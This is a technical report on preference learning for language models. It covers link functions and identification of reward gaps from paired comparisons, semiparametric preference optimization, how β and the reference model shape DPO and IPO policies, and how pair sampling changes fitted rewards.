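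A family of links lies between these two. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) treats each comparison as a race to score a set number of points, with each side scoring at random at its own rate. If one point is enough to win, this is the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of points needed grows, the model approaches the normal one. When two points are needed to win, A beats C with probability 0.803 in the running example.

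The two links' predictions differ more when the reward gap is large. Suppose that in a chain of seven responses, each beats the next 2/3 of the time. The first would then beat the last 98.5% of the time under the logistic link and 99.5% under the normal link. About 500 comparisons of the first and last responses would put these predictions two standard errors apart, if the trainer already knew the probabilities for the six steps accurately.

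The choice of link also affects how the fit translates lopsided votes into rewards. Under the logistic link, the reward gap for a pair that splits 99 to 1 is 11.3 times the gap for a pair that splits 60 to 40. The ratio is 9.2 under the normal link and 98 under a Cauchy link, which allows for frequent extreme errors. The assumed link therefore matters most for estimating how much worse a very bad response is than a mediocre one.

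### What an unknown link leaves identified

With only two responses and an unknown link function, comparisons identify only which response has the higher reward. A win rate of 2/3 is compatible with any positive reward gap, because some increasing link function maps that gap to 2/3.

A third response adds a little information about the rewards. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) shows that for three alternatives, a reward with an unknown increasing link can explain the choices if and only if they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Many different rewards usually fit. Suppose B beat C only 60% of the time, with the other two probabilities unchanged. The reward gap between A and B would have to be larger than the gap between B and C, because A beats B more often. If we set A's reward to 1 and C's to 0, B's could be anything between 0 and 1/2.

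In the original running example, however, A beats B exactly as often as B beats C. The two reward gaps must be equal, so B has a reward of 1/2. This conclusion holds for any strictly increasing link, and it suggests a way to measure rewards without knowing the link.

The trainer can compare reward gaps by counting equal steps between responses. Suppose six steps lead from response A down to response B, three more lead from B down to response C, and at each step the higher response beats the next one 55% of the time. The reward gap between A and B is then twice the gap between B and C, and the trainer can work this out without knowing what reward gap corresponds to 55%. Steps at 51% would allow finer measurements.

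The economist Gérard Debreu turned this idea into a theorem in 1958. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, gives a modern statement with two conditions:

- *The quadruple condition.* A beats B at least as often as C beats D if and only if A beats C at least as often as B beats D. Any strictly increasing link implies this, because both statements say that r(A) + r(D) is at least r(B) + r(C).
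- *Solvability.* If A beats B with a probability of at least q and beats C with a probability of at most q, there is some response that A beats with probability exactly q. This ensures that the ruler has no missing marks.

Together they guarantee that a reward and a strictly increasing link explain the choices. Davidson and Marschak add that any two such rewards differ only in their zero point and unit. The data therefore identify the ratio of any two reward gaps, but not their absolute sizes.

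The theorem fails when the link becomes flat. Ryan constructs a case in which the better option never wins more than 75% of the time, however large the reward gap. Evaluators who sometimes answer without reading could produce this pattern. For example, if three responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, the first beats the second 55% of the time, but both beat the third exactly 75% of the time, which violates the quadruple condition. A trainer could still measure large gaps by adding up small ones, because the link is flat only beyond a certain gap size.

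Choices that always go the same way cause the same difficulty. Davidson and Marschak give the example of people who always choose six cents over five and a large sum over nothing, although the second gap is plainly larger.

Models with a single link also fail when some comparisons are easier than others. Ryan notes that people rarely choose an option that is transparently worse in every respect, and that these models cannot accommodate this. If two answers are identical except that one contains an arithmetic slip, nearly every evaluator will pick the correct one. The same evaluators may split 70 to 30 over two quite different essays whose rewards are further apart. Using a single link to infer reward differences from both kinds of pair would therefore give inconsistent results.

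Restrictions on the reward can sometimes make up for limited comparisons. In 1992 the econometrician Rosa Matzkin showed that choices can identify both the reward function and the noise distribution, without assuming a formula for either, if the reward satisfies certain shape restrictions. One such restriction is that doubling every feature of an option doubles its reward.

The distribution of the random terms cannot be identified from the link, even when the link is fully known. The Gumbel distribution gives the logistic link, but *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that other distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs. Of these, only the Gumbel also reproduces Luce's model for choices among three options. In a follow-up, Yellott found two different noise distributions that agree on every choice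 experiment with three objects. This ambiguity doesn't affect the reward gaps, but it matters to a trainer who uses pairwise data to predict which of several responses an evaluator would pick.

### Learning a policy without knowing the link

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, by Nathan Kallus of Netflix and Cornell University, applies these ideas to language models. It assumes that choices follow

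P(y beats y′) = F(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where both the reward r and the link F are unknown. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a set limit on divergence from the reference model. With KL as the divergence, this policy has the familiar form, and β takes whatever value makes the policy just meet the limit. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for the prompt.

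The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Let t be the log-ratio for y minus the log-ratio for y′. Then

P(y beats y′) = G(t), where G(t) = F(βt).

Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through one number, the index t. The model is called semiparametric because the index is structured but the link G has no assumed formula. DPO uses the same index but fixes G as the logistic curve.

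The unknown unit of reward now doesn't affect the policy, because the limit on divergence determines β. In the running example with equal reference probabilities, the policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 has a divergence of 0.143. If the trainer used the smaller gaps from the normal link and kept that limit, β would fall from 1 to 0.62, but the policy would be exactly the same.

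The shape of the rewards still matters, so the paper needs an identification condition. If some non-decreasing function m maps a candidate policy's index to the true index for every pair, the candidate explains the choices perfectly with a suitable link. The condition requires that the log-ratios of any such candidate match the true ones up to a common scale factor and a prompt-specific constant, so that the candidate would lead to the right policy.

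A theorem shows when the condition holds. For any gap u that a candidate's index can produce and any small gap v, the comparisons must include three responses to one prompt with gaps of u and v between successive responses, and the sampling distribution must cover all three pairs. The true gaps are m(u) and m(v), and they add up, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only non-decreasing solutions are straight lines through the origin. If m cubed each gap, for example, two gaps of 1 would stay at 1 but their total would go from 2 to 8, so the true gaps would no longer add up. This contradiction could not arise if each prompt had only two possible responses.

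The theorem concerns pairs that the sampling distribution could produce, so a dataset with a single comparison per prompt doesn't necessarily violate its assumptions. The prompts and responses need to vary enough to cover the whole range of reward gaps. Comparing only excellent responses with terrible ones would leave out the small gaps.

### Three ways to fit the policy

The paper develops three learners. Profiled SPO, which follows a 1983 method by Stephen Cosslett, finds the best-fitting non-decreasing link for each candidate policy and then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. To fit the link, it sorts the comparisons by their index and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they decrease, so that outcomes of 0, 1, 0 and 1 become probabilities of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The method converges to the right policy under the paper's assumptions, but Kallus does not prove a rate of convergence,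 and small changes in the policy can make the likelihood jump.

Orthogonalised SPO instead estimates the link by smoothing, predicting each comparison from a weighted share of wins among comparisons with a similar index. Roger Klein and Richard Spady introduced the underlying approach in 1993. Errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect, so halving them cuts their contribution to the policy error to about a quarter. The method alone cannot distinguish a policy from its mirror image, which would favour the worst responses, so the trainer checks afterwards that a higher index goes with more wins.

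Ranking SPO avoids estimating the link by looking at two comparisons at a time. When the second response won one comparison and lost another, its index should usually be higher in the first. Ranking many such pairs of comparisons gives information about the relative sizes of gaps, which predicting each winner separately would not. The practical version, PoP-DPO, changes one line of DPO. If s is the index in favour of the winner, DPO has a loss of log(1 + exp(−s)) for each comparison, while PoP-DPO has a loss of

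log(1 + exp(−s₁ − s₂))

for each pair of comparisons. The paper's theorem covers exact ranking, not this logistic substitute.

For sufficiently simple classes of policies, the errors of both the orthogonalised and ranking methods shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, the usual rate for a model with a known link. For flexible classes, the two methods' rates can differ greatly. In one case Kallus works out, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data with the orthogonalised method and about 4,000 times as much with the ranking method.

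### Experiments with a misspecified link

Both of the paper's experiments simulate the labels, so that the true reward is known and only the link changes. In the first, each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers and has ten possible responses. A small neural network defines the reward. The link is

½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

where u is the reward gap and σ is the logistic curve. It is as if a coin toss either added s to the gap or subtracted it before the evaluator chose. At s = 0 the link is logistic, and the experiment raises s to 1.5.

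Under the largest shift, the higher-reward option wins 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 2. A logistic fit, which estimates gaps from log-odds, would make the second gap look 11.5 times as large as the first, when it is only twice as large.

Kallus trained each method on 1,000 comparisons, repeated the experiment 1,000 times and measured the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well with the logistic link. As s grew, DPO and PoP-DPO both got worse, although PoP-DPO held up better at small shifts. Profiled SPO's reward was lower but barely changed with s. Orthogonalised SPO did best throughout.

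In the second experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model lightly fine-tuned on UltraFeedback responses, generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored the responses, and Kallus rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of one. The simulated labels came from a similar link without the factor of 4. Each method then trained a small set of additional weights for 100 steps, with four comparisons per step.

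At a KL divergence of 0.5, the methods performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO again fell behind as the shift grew. This time PoP-DPO was the most stable alternative, while the other two gave noisy results and needed 5% of the logistic curve mixed in to keep training stable. The experiment used four repetitions and 64 evaluation prompts, so it supports only the direction of the effect, and Kallus advises reading it qualitatively.

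These results are good evidence that assuming the wrong link can harm a policy and that a trainer can reduce the harm. They don't show how far human choices depart from the logistic link. The simulated evaluators also use the same link on every prompt, as the theory requires. Evaluators who were three times as sharp on some prompts would violate that assumption, and none of the three methods would correct for it. Rich comparisons within each prompt could still identify that prompt's reward gaps up to scale, but each prompt would have its own unknown scale.

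### Noise that differs between pairs

A weaker assumption allows the noise to vary freely from pair to pair. In work published in 1975 and 1985, the econometrician Charles Manski required only that the difference between the random terms have a median of zero for every pair. The response with the higher reward then wins more than half the time, but we can infer only which reward is higher, whether that response wins 51% or 99% of the time.

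Majority votes can be enough to identify the relative weights in a reward with a simple form. Suppose the reward is a positive weight times accuracy plus a positive weight times caution. If a response with one more unit of accuracy and 1.5 fewer units of caution than its rival wins a majority, the accuracy weight must be more than 1.5 times the caution weight. If another response has one more unit of accuracy and two fewer units of caution than its rival and loses the vote, the ratio must be less than 2. With enough pairs in between, the data identify the ratio exactly.

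This approach needs more data. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard showed in 1990 that the error of Manski's estimator shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so making it ten times as accurate takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. The approach also fails for flexible reward models. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* points out that such a model could raise or lower rewards by varying amounts without changing which response in any pair is better, and the majority preferences would stay the same. Training on the signs alone would still produce a policy that is optimal for some reward that ranks the responses correctly. A related method can help when evaluators disagree.

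*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) allows more kinds of noise than a common link does, but still restricts it. In its model, the choice probability depends on the reward gap divided by a distance, which represents how hard the two options are to compare. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two options can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. The model permits some violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. No common link fits these probabilities. The moderate utility model fits them using a logistic curve, reward gaps of 1.39 between A and B and 0.81 between B and C, and distances of 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C and 2.6 for A–C.

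The model still excludes some patterns. In this example, A must beat C at least 60% of the time, because its advantage over C must be at least as clear as the weaker of the two steps. With the added flexibility, however, other distances would fit the same three probabilities with different reward gaps, so these choices no longer determine even the relative sizes of the gaps.

The order of responses is easier to recover than their rewards, because many reward functions produce the same order. Finite data make rewards harder still to recover, even the simple weighted rewards above. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that if evaluators make no errors, a trainer can learn to predict their choices on similar pairs from a number of comparisons that grows only in proportion to the number of features. For many distributions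 of pairs, however, no method can estimate the weights efficiently from the same data.

Noise can make prediction hard too. If the sampling distribution produces mostly near-ties, the labels are almost random, and Ge and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They find that efficient prediction is possible when the pairs are well spread out and the noise near ties is limited. The trainer can also estimate the weights efficiently, with or without noise, if they can choose each pair based on the previous answers.

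## Setting the reference model and β

Even exact reward gaps don't determine the policy, because the trainer also has to choose the reference model and β. Depending on these choices, the same comparisons can produce a policy that usually gives the best response or one that gives the worst response most often.

### The penalised optimum

On each prompt, the policy π that maximises the penalised objective, average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), is

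π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model and Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β × log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β × log Z.

Putting this expression into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so only π* maximises the objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof, with τ in place of β.

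In the running example, let the reference model give A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let β be 1. Multiplying these probabilities by the exponentiated rewards of 4, 2 and 1 gives numerators of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so Z is 1.9 and the policy's probabilities are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. This policy scores log 1.9, or 0.64, on the objective. Leaving the reference model unchanged would score 0.49. Always giving A would score −0.22, because the penalty of log 5, or 1.61, is larger than A's reward of 1.39.

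In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the solved form to remove the reward model from training. The term β × log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison:

P(A beats B) = σ(β × log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β × log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]),

where σ is the logistic curve. They prove that every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has this form, apart from the constant for each prompt. DPO therefore searches for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that this reaches π* only if the model is flexible enough to express the true reward.

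The level of DPO's implied rewards depends on the reference model. With the reference probabilities above and β = 1, the implied rewards of A, B and C are 0.74, 0.05 and −0.64. With equal reference probabilities, they are 0.54, −0.15 and −0.85. The gaps between them are the same in both cases, but the levels aren't comparable across training runs.

### What the comparisons determine

Dividing the formula for π*(A) by the formula for π*(B), and writing exp(reward gap) as the choice odds, gives

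π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × (choice odds)^(1/β).

Evaluators supply only the odds of choosing one response over another. For A against B these odds are 2, so the policy's odds of producing A rather than B are 2 times the reference model's when β = 1, 1.41 times when β = 2, and 4 times when β = 0.5. In each case, β times the log of the multiplier is 0.69, which is the reward gap. Comparisons identify this product but not the policy, which also depends on the reference model and β.

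Every row below fits the same comparisons perfectly.

| Reference (A, B, C) | β | Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65, 0.24, 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.56 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 2 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

When β = 2, the most likely response is C, even though it usually loses to both other responses. This policy is the exact optimum, so the result is not a training failure. The reference model makes C 2.5 times as likely as A, and with β = 2, A's 4-to-1 choice odds over C multiply its relative probability by only 2. C becomes more likely than A once β exceeds about 1.51. If the reference probabilities were equal, A would be the most likely response at every β.

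Small values of β have the opposite effect. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes 0.1 as the standard value for DPO. At that value, the 4-to-1 odds become a multiplier of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a response that wins 80% of the time almost completely displaces the alternative unless the reference model gives the alternative a much higher probability.

If the trainer can choose any reference model, the comparisons rule out almost no policies. For example, with β = 1, a policy that gives A and B 10% probability each and C 80% requires a reference model with probabilities of about 0.03 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.91 for C. With the right reference model, the trainer can get any policy that gives every response a positive probability. Once the reference model is fixed, a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability however good it is, as Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025)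 note in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define contextual preference accuracy, which measures what DPO does aim for. It is how often evaluators choose the response whose probability, relative to the other's, is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The β = 2 policy scores as high as any policy could, because it has raised A relative to B, and B relative to C. They warn that a high score does not mean that the preferred response is now more likely than the other, or even that its probability has risen.

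A trainer who has reached the optimum for one β can calculate the optimum for another without more comparisons. To get the optimum for twice the β, the trainer multiplies each response's policy probability by its reference probability, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Doing this to the β = 1 row gives the β = 2 row. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses an approximate version for language models, which averages the policy's and the reference model's scores for each next word.

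### Sharpness and β

If evaluators were half as sharp, all their log-odds would halve. A would beat B 59% of the time instead of 67%, and beat C 67% instead of 80%. A trainer who assumed a sharpness of one and set β to 1 would then get the policy 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38, the same policy that β = 2 gave with the original evaluators. Halving sharpness has the same effect as doubling β because both halve the exponent in exp(reward/β).

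Kruzhilov (2026) expresses this as an identification problem in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The coefficient in DPO's loss equals the penalty weight divided by the scale of the evaluators' noise, and the comparisons cannot separate the two. A coefficient of 0.1 could be a penalty weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of one, or a weight of 0.2 with a noise scale of two.

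Two projects that both report β = 0.1 may be penalising departures from the reference model at different rates. If one hires careful experts and the other hires people who rush, the experts will favour one response more consistently in each comparison, and the policy trained on their choices will move further from the reference model, even if both groups want the same things.

### Limiting the divergence

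A trainer can avoid this dependence by fixing how far the policy may move and letting β adjust, as *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* does. In the running example with the unequal reference model, a KL limit of 0.16 leads to β = 1. If sharpness halves, the same limit leads to β = 0.5 and the same policy.

The limit has to be tight enough to constrain the policy. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of 1.61 from the unequal reference model, so any limit above 1.61 permits always giving A, despite the reference probabilities.

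Fixing β only sets an upper bound on the divergence. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) derives the simple bound that the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. In the running example with β = 1, the gain is 0.32, so the bound is twice the actual divergence of 0.16. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, so can this bound.

A divergence limit still leaves the trainer with three choices. The first is the limit itself, which comparison data cannot determine. The limit applies to the average divergence over prompts, so it corrects an error of scale only if the error is the same on every prompt. In the earlier example of two prompts, the better response wins 75% of the time on the first and 67% on the second. The first nevertheless has the smaller true reward gap, because evaluators are three times as sharp on it. With β = 1 and equal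 reference probabilities, the policy's divergence from the reference model is 0.13 on the first prompt and 0.06 on the second, so the prompt with the smaller gap accounts for more than two thirds of the total.

The best policy also depends on the kind of divergence. KL is not symmetric, and a trainer could limit KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). With the same rewards, the unequal reference model and the same limit of 0.16, the best policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28. This makes C slightly more likely than B, whereas under the usual divergence B was more likely, at 0.32 to C's 0.26. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* covers a family of divergences, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds an alternative to DPO on the chi-squared divergence.

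Finally, the trainer still has to choose the reference model, since the limit measures distance from it.

### Unanimous preferences

The penalty stops working when a preference is unanimous, as it always is for a pair that evaluators compared only once. The fitted reward gap is then infinite and stays infinite when divided by β, so the policy never gives the losing response, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify this as a weakness of DPO.

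They demonstrated the problem with three responses and one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained a policy with DPO for 18,000 steps, ten times at each of several values of β, and it always converged on giving A every time. Language models don't usually reach this extreme, because training ends sooner and each prompt shares its parameters with all the others. But then the length of training or the shape of the network limits the policy, and β limits it less than the formula suggests.

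Training a separate reward model can reduce the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that such models underfit unanimous data in practice, partly because trainers discourage large rewards. In the earlier example of ten wins out of ten, the stronger penalty on large rewards gave a reward gap of 2.8. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the winner gets 94% of the policy's probability at β = 1 and 64% at β = 5, so β again affects the policy.

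"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposes identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. That probability can't exceed one, so the penalty always has some effect. For two responses with equal reference probabilities and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 99% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 52% at β = 5. Because IPO has a different target, it does not produce the policy that maximises penalised reward, even where the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

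In 2023, Eric Mitchell proposed another reply, which keeps the log-odds but assumes that evaluators mislabel a fixed share of pairs. The trainer chooses this share, which determines the fitted gap for a unanimous pair. With a share of 10%, the gap is log 9, or 2.20, and the winner gets a probability of 90% at β = 1 and 61% at β = 5.

### Experiments that change β

Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01, with five runs at each value and the same learning rate throughout. Divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per word fragment when β was 0.002, compared with 0.54 when β was 0.01. At the smallest values the policy hardly moved, although according to the formula for the optimum, the smallest β should have moved it furthest.

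This happened because β also multiplies the size of each training update. At the start of training, the slope of the DPO loss for a pair is exactly β/2. Kruzhilov assumes that learning effectively stops once the slope falls below some threshold t. The policy then changes the log-odds of a pair by

(1/β) × log(β/t − 1).

If β is below 2t, training fails to make progress. The change is largest when β is about 4.6t and shrinks as β increases further. A fuller sweep of β showed roughly the same pattern. The experiment used a basic optimiser, which makes the effect easy to see, whereas the adaptive optimisers that most trainers use partly hide it.

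A second experiment shows that the loss reveals little about the policy. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared a run with β = 0.01 with one that doubled β and halved the learning rate. Their losses on held-out comparisons were nearly identical, so the two policies fit evaluators' choices about equally well. But one had moved about three times as far from the reference model, and their scores differed by about 14 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model. In a similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3, one policy's divergence from the reference model was about ten times the other's. Such policies are observationally equivalent in practice, so no amount of extra comparison data would have shown which to prefer.

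The effect on update size may also explain why papers disagree about what β does. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences, the reverse of its role at the optimum. That reading can be correct in a short run with a small β. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) defines β as the inverse of the penalty weight, so its values must be inverted to recover that weight.

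Other sweeps suggest that there is no generally good setting:

- *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 19.2% at β = 0.01 to 10.4% at 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1, 8.3% at 0.3 and 6.6% at 0.8.
- *Learning from Saturated Data* found the opposite with noisy pairs that a model had labelled itself. The share of problems solved on the first attempt was 5.06% at β = 0.1 and 13.56% in the best run, which used β = 5. The researchers also tuned other settings, so β may not account for the whole gain, and plain supervised training still did better.
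- *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) changed only β. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut disagreement among the system's agents from 93.9% to 72.5% and raised their joint accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6%.
- *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences on a task of recognising paraphrases, with 283,000 pairs and the same starting model.

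The second result is consistent with the problem of unanimous preferences. DPO treats each preference label as certain, so a wrong one can do more damage when β is small. The last result is unsurprising for a task with two possible labels, one of them correct, because the policy only has to rank the correct label first, and it can do that with many values of β. β can have a larger effect on what the model writes when answers are open-ended.

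### Experiments that change the reference model

Few experiments vary the reference model alone. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes work by Yixin Liu and co-workers on Mistral 7B. Lowering β to weaken the penalty raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.36 to 16.25, but weakening it further reduced the score. Replacing the reference model with a stronger one then raised the score to 20.25, about the same gain as from adjusting β. A Llama 3 reference model, a poor match for Mistral, did less well.

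By contrast, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found that six of seven reference models led to similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The exception was Phi-3-Medium, which was often confidently wrong about which response evaluators preferred. They trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each of the seven reference models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each run made one pass through 5,000 comparisons from either UltraFeedback (three repetitions) or SafeRLHF (five repetitions).

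Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference model mainly keeps the text coherent, and compare it to ridge regression, which shrinks estimates towards zero even though nobody believes zero is the right answer. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Their accuracy measure counts how often the policy gives the winner a higher probability per word fragment than the loser. In the running example with β = 1, the unequal and equal reference models both produce policies that put all three pairs in the right order, so pair accuracy is the same for both, even though one policy gives A 42% of the time and the other 57%. All the runs also started from the same small model and lasted at most 200 steps, so the policies had little time to move towards different optima. Wu and Echarghaoui add that they did not tune β and that their reference models performed similarly to begin with.

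Trainers sometimes build the reference model from the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the responses, but when it isn't available, as with one dialogue dataset, they first train a reference model on the winning responses only. The evaluators' choices then affect the policy twice, through the reference model and through the preference training. In the running example, if evaluators see the three pairs equally often, A makes up 49% of the winning responses, B 33% and C 18%. With those reference probabilities and β = 1, the policy gives A 70% of the time, compared with 57% when the reference probabilities are equal.

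### What to report

A value of β on its own tells readers very little. Someone who wants to know how much of a policy came from evaluators and how much from the trainer also needs:

- the exact reference model, how the trainer produced it, and whether its training data included winning responses from the same comparisons;
- the loss written out in full, because papers give β different meanings, along with the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of training;
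- the divergence that the finished policy reached, which prompts the trainer measured it on, and whether the figure is per response or per word fragment;
- any label smoothing, penalty on large rewards or early stopping that kept the gaps for unanimous pairs finite;
- the quality of the text that the policy generates, since loss and pair accuracy can be the same for very different policies.

Reporting results for several values of β is more useful than reporting them for one. In a test on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, Rafailov and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 5 and plotted average reward against divergence from the reference model throughout training. Readers could then compare methods at the same divergence. Trainers on real projects don't know the true reward, but they can still report the values of β at which their conclusions change. In the running example,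 the trainer would report that A is the most likely response for any β below 1.51 with the unequal reference model, and for every β with the equal one.

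## Testing whether the result depends on which pairs were compared

A trainer decides which pairs evaluators see. In the running example, the trainer could show all three pairs equally often or show C in most comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model describes evaluators' choices, and the model being trained is flexible enough to express the true reward, how often each pair appears affects only the precision of the estimates. If either condition fails, it also changes the values that the estimates converge to with unlimited data. Wills and colleagues treat the two failures as separate limits on DPO. Differences between scores may be unable to represent the preferences, or the policy may be unable to produce the right scores.

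### The fit as a weighted compromise

Suppose A beats B with probability p, and the fitted rewards predict q. The average loss on comparisons of A and B is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the loss that remains when the prediction is exact, so it doesn't depend on the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues add this up over all pairs and show that training minimises

sum over pairs of (share of comparisons) × KL(true probability ‖ predicted probability).

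Fitting therefore projects the data onto the closest Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to errors on pairs that were shown more often.

If some set of rewards predicts every pair exactly, all the KL terms are zero at those rewards, so the weights don't affect which rewards fit best. In the running example, the rewards 1.39, 0.69 and 0 do this. If a trainer splits 1,700 comparisons equally among the three pairs, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of 0.07. With only 100 comparisons of A and B and 800 of each other pair, the standard error is 0.10. The estimate converges to 0.69 under both splits. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies this situation, in which the trainer's only problem is how to spend a limited labelling budget.

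Now suppose A still beats B 2/3 of the time, and B still beats C 2/3 of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. No rewards can match all three probabilities, so the fit can only be approximate. The table shows the result when the trainer draws the two responses in each pair independently. The policies shown are for equal reference probabilities and β = 1.

| Share of draws (A, B, C) | Share of comparisons (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Fitted rewards (A, B, C) | Policy (A, B, C) |
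|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.73, 0.37, 0 | 0.46, 0.32, 0.22 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 6%, 47%, 47% | 0.50, 0.59, 0 | 0.37, 0.40, 0.22 |

In the second row, B has become the most likely response, although most evaluators prefer A to B and A to C. Comparisons of A with B are rare in that dataset, so getting them wrong barely worsens the overall fit. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 48% of the time, when the true figure is 67%.

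Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, with an unrestricted policy and independent draws that can produce every response, the DPO solution is the same for all sampling distributions if and only if the Bradley–Terry model fits the choice probabilities exactly. The "if" direction follows from the projection. For the "only if" direction, if a trainer draws almost nothing but A and B, the solution must match the probability that A beats B. Since the trainer could have concentrated on any other pair instead, a solution that never changes must match the probability for every pair, so a single set of rewards fits them all.

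### Ranking by average win rate

Even when the model is wrong, the fitted rewards make each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. A small increase in a response's reward improves the predictions for rivals it beats more often than predicted and worsens them for rivals it beats less often than predicted. At the best fit, these effects cancel.

When the trainer draws both responses independently, this average is the Borda score, the probability that a response beats a rival drawn from the sampling distribution. Drawing the same response twice counts as half a win. All responses then face the same mix of rivals, so a higher reward always means a higher predicted average. The fitted rewards therefore rank the responses by Borda score.

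In the altered example, A has a Borda score of 0.59 and B has 0.50 when A, B and C are sampled equally. When their shares of the draws are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, A has 0.60 and B has 0.62. B overtakes A once C makes up more than 71% of the draws, because B does better than A against C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the result for uniformly drawn pairs and a reward model that can give each response any value. They use it to study what they call hidden context, anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the evaluator's identity or instructions. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend it to DPO and other sampling distributions. Under DPO, a response with a higher score has a higher ratio of policy to reference probability, but the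 highest-scoring response may not be the most likely one.

The result does not hold for every way of choosing pairs. If a project compares one response only with strong alternatives and another only with weak ones, the second can win more often and still receive a lower reward.

### Identity preference optimization

IPO depends on the sampling distribution even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In this report's notation, the closed form that Chen and colleagues give for its solution is

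π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(Borda score of y / β).

Here β is the inverse of the penalty weight. The Borda score replaces the reward, so its size matters as well as the ranking it gives.

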